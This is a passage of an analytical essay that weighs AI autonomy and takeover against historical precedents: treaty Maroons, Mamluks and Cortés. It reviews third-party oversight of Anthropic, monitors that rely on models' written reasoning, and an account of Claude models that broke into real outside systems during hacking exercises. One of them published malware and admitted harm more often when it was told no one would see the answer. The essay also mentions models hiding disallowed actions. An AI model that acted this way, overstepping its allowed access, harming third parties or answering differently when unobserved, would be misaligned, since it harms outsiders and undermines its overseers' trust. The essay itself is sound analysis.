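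If AIs became the stronger side, people would need a patron too. The Saamaka could take Suriname to an international court, but it is hard to think of a larger power that humanity could appeal to against AIs.

### Six desks at Anthropic

The white men who lived in Trelawny Town could count the newcomers and see who was carrying a gun, and they did not have to establish what Cudjoe wanted. People hope that inspecting AIs will show both what they are doing and what they want, but efforts to establish what they want are going badly.

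The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across many situations. It adds that this could be wrong because the models might be hiding abilities, they might recognise tests more often than the company thinks, or their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

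In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agree, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The models therefore looked safe for much the same reason that a small Maroon band looked safe to a planter, which is little evidence of what either would do with more power.

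The reviewers had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced an arrangement closer to the Jamaican one, but these reviewers had started too early to benefit from it. Six METR staff received company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave up its veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

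Anthropic kept the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. That is useful, but readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

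Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government. Gyges is right about authority, but that does not make the access worthless, since an inspector whom a company throws out can at least tell the public.

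The whites who lived in Jamaica's Maroon towns as the governor's representatives had the opposite problem, because within a generation they were running the towns they had come to watch. They also watched the Maroons themselves, whereas METR's staff mostly inspect the developer. An autonomous AI would need inspectors of its own, and it might regard them much as Quao's supporters regarded the resident whites.

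Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, has not solved the problem of aims either. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand its models fully, which proved difficult, to working on tools that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are showing promise, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift the year before, as Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

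Lindsey argues for hurrying because researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write down before they act, and newer models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

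Inspectors of AIs can, however, return a model to an earlier moment, change what it sees, and watch what it does. No governor could put Cudjoe back in February 1739 with a full storehouse to find out whether he would still have made peace. Anthropic used this method on the incidents in its September assessment and learned more from it than from the models' explanations of their own behavior. The method works only while people hold a copy of the model, which an AI bargaining for autonomy might well ask them to give up.

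### What the break-ins show about motives

The incidents happened during exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice system. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Across seven runs, four models got into real systems belonging to other people.

The models behaved differently once there. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, because the name matched, that the exercise included it. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points, it usually carried on attacking, so it may have stopped by luck.

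Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In the reruns, stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When asked about the harm afterwards, it was more likely to admit it if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

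Anthropic first said that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, but it now thinks this claim was too strong to base on the models' own statements. It also told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei conceded that it could have been handled better. A critic's list of complaints, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), includes the letter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

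A misconfiguration cannot be the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September don't look much like flight. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The models crossed a boundary to finish their assigned work. Some tried to stop the task, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort it.

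The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an AI that wanted to stay at large had some opportunity to try. The lack of any sign that one did is slight evidence against such a wish. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that these models want autonomy, and a 20 per cent chance that a model that wanted it would show it here. Seeing no sign of it should lower the first estimate only to about 8 per cent. Lindsey also mentions other cases in which Claude and other AI systems tried to cover up disallowed actions, so the lack of concealment in these incidents does not show how AIs behave generally.

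The break-ins matter for coexistence because they show that an AI can do as much damage as a Maroon raid without wanting to leave. A promise of autonomy would not have prevented any of them. Newer models do better in simulated tests. Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. But Anthropic's checks before release had not detected the original problem, so good results on the tests that replaced them are only moderately reassuring.

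### The Mamluks and Cortés

Writers who expect AIs to take over favour other precedents. One is the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom medieval Muslim rulers bought as boys, trained for years and usually freed. In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt built a regiment of about a thousand and housed it on an island in the Nile. He died during a French crusade, which his Mamluks then defeated. His son Turanshah came to take the throne and began threatening to replace the Mamluks' commanders, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. They kept buying and training new boys, so they controlled their own recruitment.

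The Mamluks were already inside the government, armed and well paid, and had little to gain by leaving. AIs working in companies are more like the Mamluks than the Maroons of the Cockpit Country. The critic Mowshowitz quotes says Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Turanshah's threat also looks uncomfortably like a plan to replace one model with another.

However, looking only at the Mamluks of 1250 leaves out the slave soldiers who did not take power. The Turkish guards of the Abbasid caliphs murdered one caliph in 861 and dominated several others, but left the dynasty in place. The Ottoman sultans' Janissaries killed Osman II in 1622, but Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826 and the dynasty lasted almost another century. Training slaves as soldiers was dangerous for rulers, but it did not usually lead to former slaves ruling as sultans.

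Cairo prospered after the Mamluks took power, and they stopped a Mongol invasion, which some people find reassuring. Most Egyptians exchanged one set of rulers for another, and the new rulers still needed their farmers. An AI that could do without human labour would lack that reason to look after anyone.

The other popular example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. This brief version of the story suggests that a tiny force with better technology and planning can topple an empire of millions, and that a clever AI would need few resources to do the same.

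The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered the Aztecs alone. Indigenous allies, above all from the rival state of Tlaxcala, supplied most of the fighters, and smallpox killed huge numbers of the defenders. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses, and the survivors recovered in Tlaxcala. Superior weapons helped, but without allies who hated the Aztecs more than they feared him, Cortés would probably have failed.

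This is worrying because an AI might not need to overpower humanity if rival governments each wanted it as an ally, but it is also reassuring because a united opposition might defeat a fairly capable AI. Tlaxcala received privileges from Spain, including a degree of self-government, which is roughly what treaty Maroons got for helping a stronger power. The Tlaxcalans had not expected Spain to rule the whole country.

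Cortés came for gold and land, so his expedition is weak evidence about an AI that wants only to be left alone. But it shows how people may misjudge a newcomer whose aims they cannot check.

The weight a forecaster gives each of these precedents can largely determine the forecast. Suppose someone puts the chance of a lasting peace at 60 per cent if an AI's situation resembles that of the treaty Maroons, 10 per cent if it resembles the Mamluks' and 5 per cent if it resembles that of Cortés. If they weight the three cases at 80, 10 and 10 per cent, according to how much they think each resembles AI, the overall chance is 49.5 per cent. Changing only the weights, to 20, 40 and 40 per cent, lowers it to 18 per cent.

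There is no agreed way to set those weights, but the AI's strength and position should count for more than how dramatic the precedent is. A weak AI that wanted to leave would be most like the Maroons, while one that ran much of a government and feared replacement would be more like the Mamluks. The same AI could go from weak to powerful in a few years, so a treaty that suited it at first might not suit it for long.

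### Objections to the comparison with slavery

Comparing AIs with enslaved people or Maroons can seem to repeat the insult of slaveholders, who treated human beings as equipment.

In "Enslaved Minds" (2020), Kanta Dihal, who studies portrayals of AI, examines the connection between slave revolts and stories about robot uprisings. These stories have borrowed from slave revolts since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which took the word "robot" from a Czech word for forced labour. The owners in them want servants with human abilities but no claim to human treatment, and are horrified when the servants rebel. Dihal's work is a warning that expectations of AI revolt may come partly from slaveholders' fear of the people they enslaved.

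That warning also applies to the history, since a forecast about AI that relies on planters such as Edward Long and Bryan Edwards could repeat their exaggerations. That risk is a good reason to check such sources against Maroon tradition and colonial accounts, but not to ignore how the two sides bargained.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson raises a different objection in "Robots Should Be Slaves" (2010). She argues that robots are tools that people design and own, and that treating them as persons takes attention from real people and lets manufacturers avoid responsibility. She later regretted the title because readers could not separate the word "slave" from the enslavement of human beings. On her view, an AI cannot be a party to a settlement, and if it resists shutdown, its makers have built a faulty product and should answer for it.

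The usual reply is that a strategic comparison does not imply moral equivalence. Fearon's model applies to any two parties that can hurt each other and would do better to settle, so it covers both Stalin's demand for Finnish islands and Cudjoe's war, whatever the merits of their causes. Maroons had a right to their freedom whether or not they could defend it, while an AI might be able to defend itself without having such a right.

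This reply answers the charge of moral equivalence, but words such as "escape" and "freedom" can still make readers sympathize with whoever is escaping. Readers who know that the Maroons were in the right may assume without noticing that the AI is too, while others may fear the AI as the planters feared the Maroons.

Bryson's position also implies that developers can still limit the number of claimants by building fewer AIs with lasting goals of their own, an option that bargaining theory tends to leave out. Jamaica's planters could similarly have had fewer Maroons by enslaving fewer people, but they chose not to.
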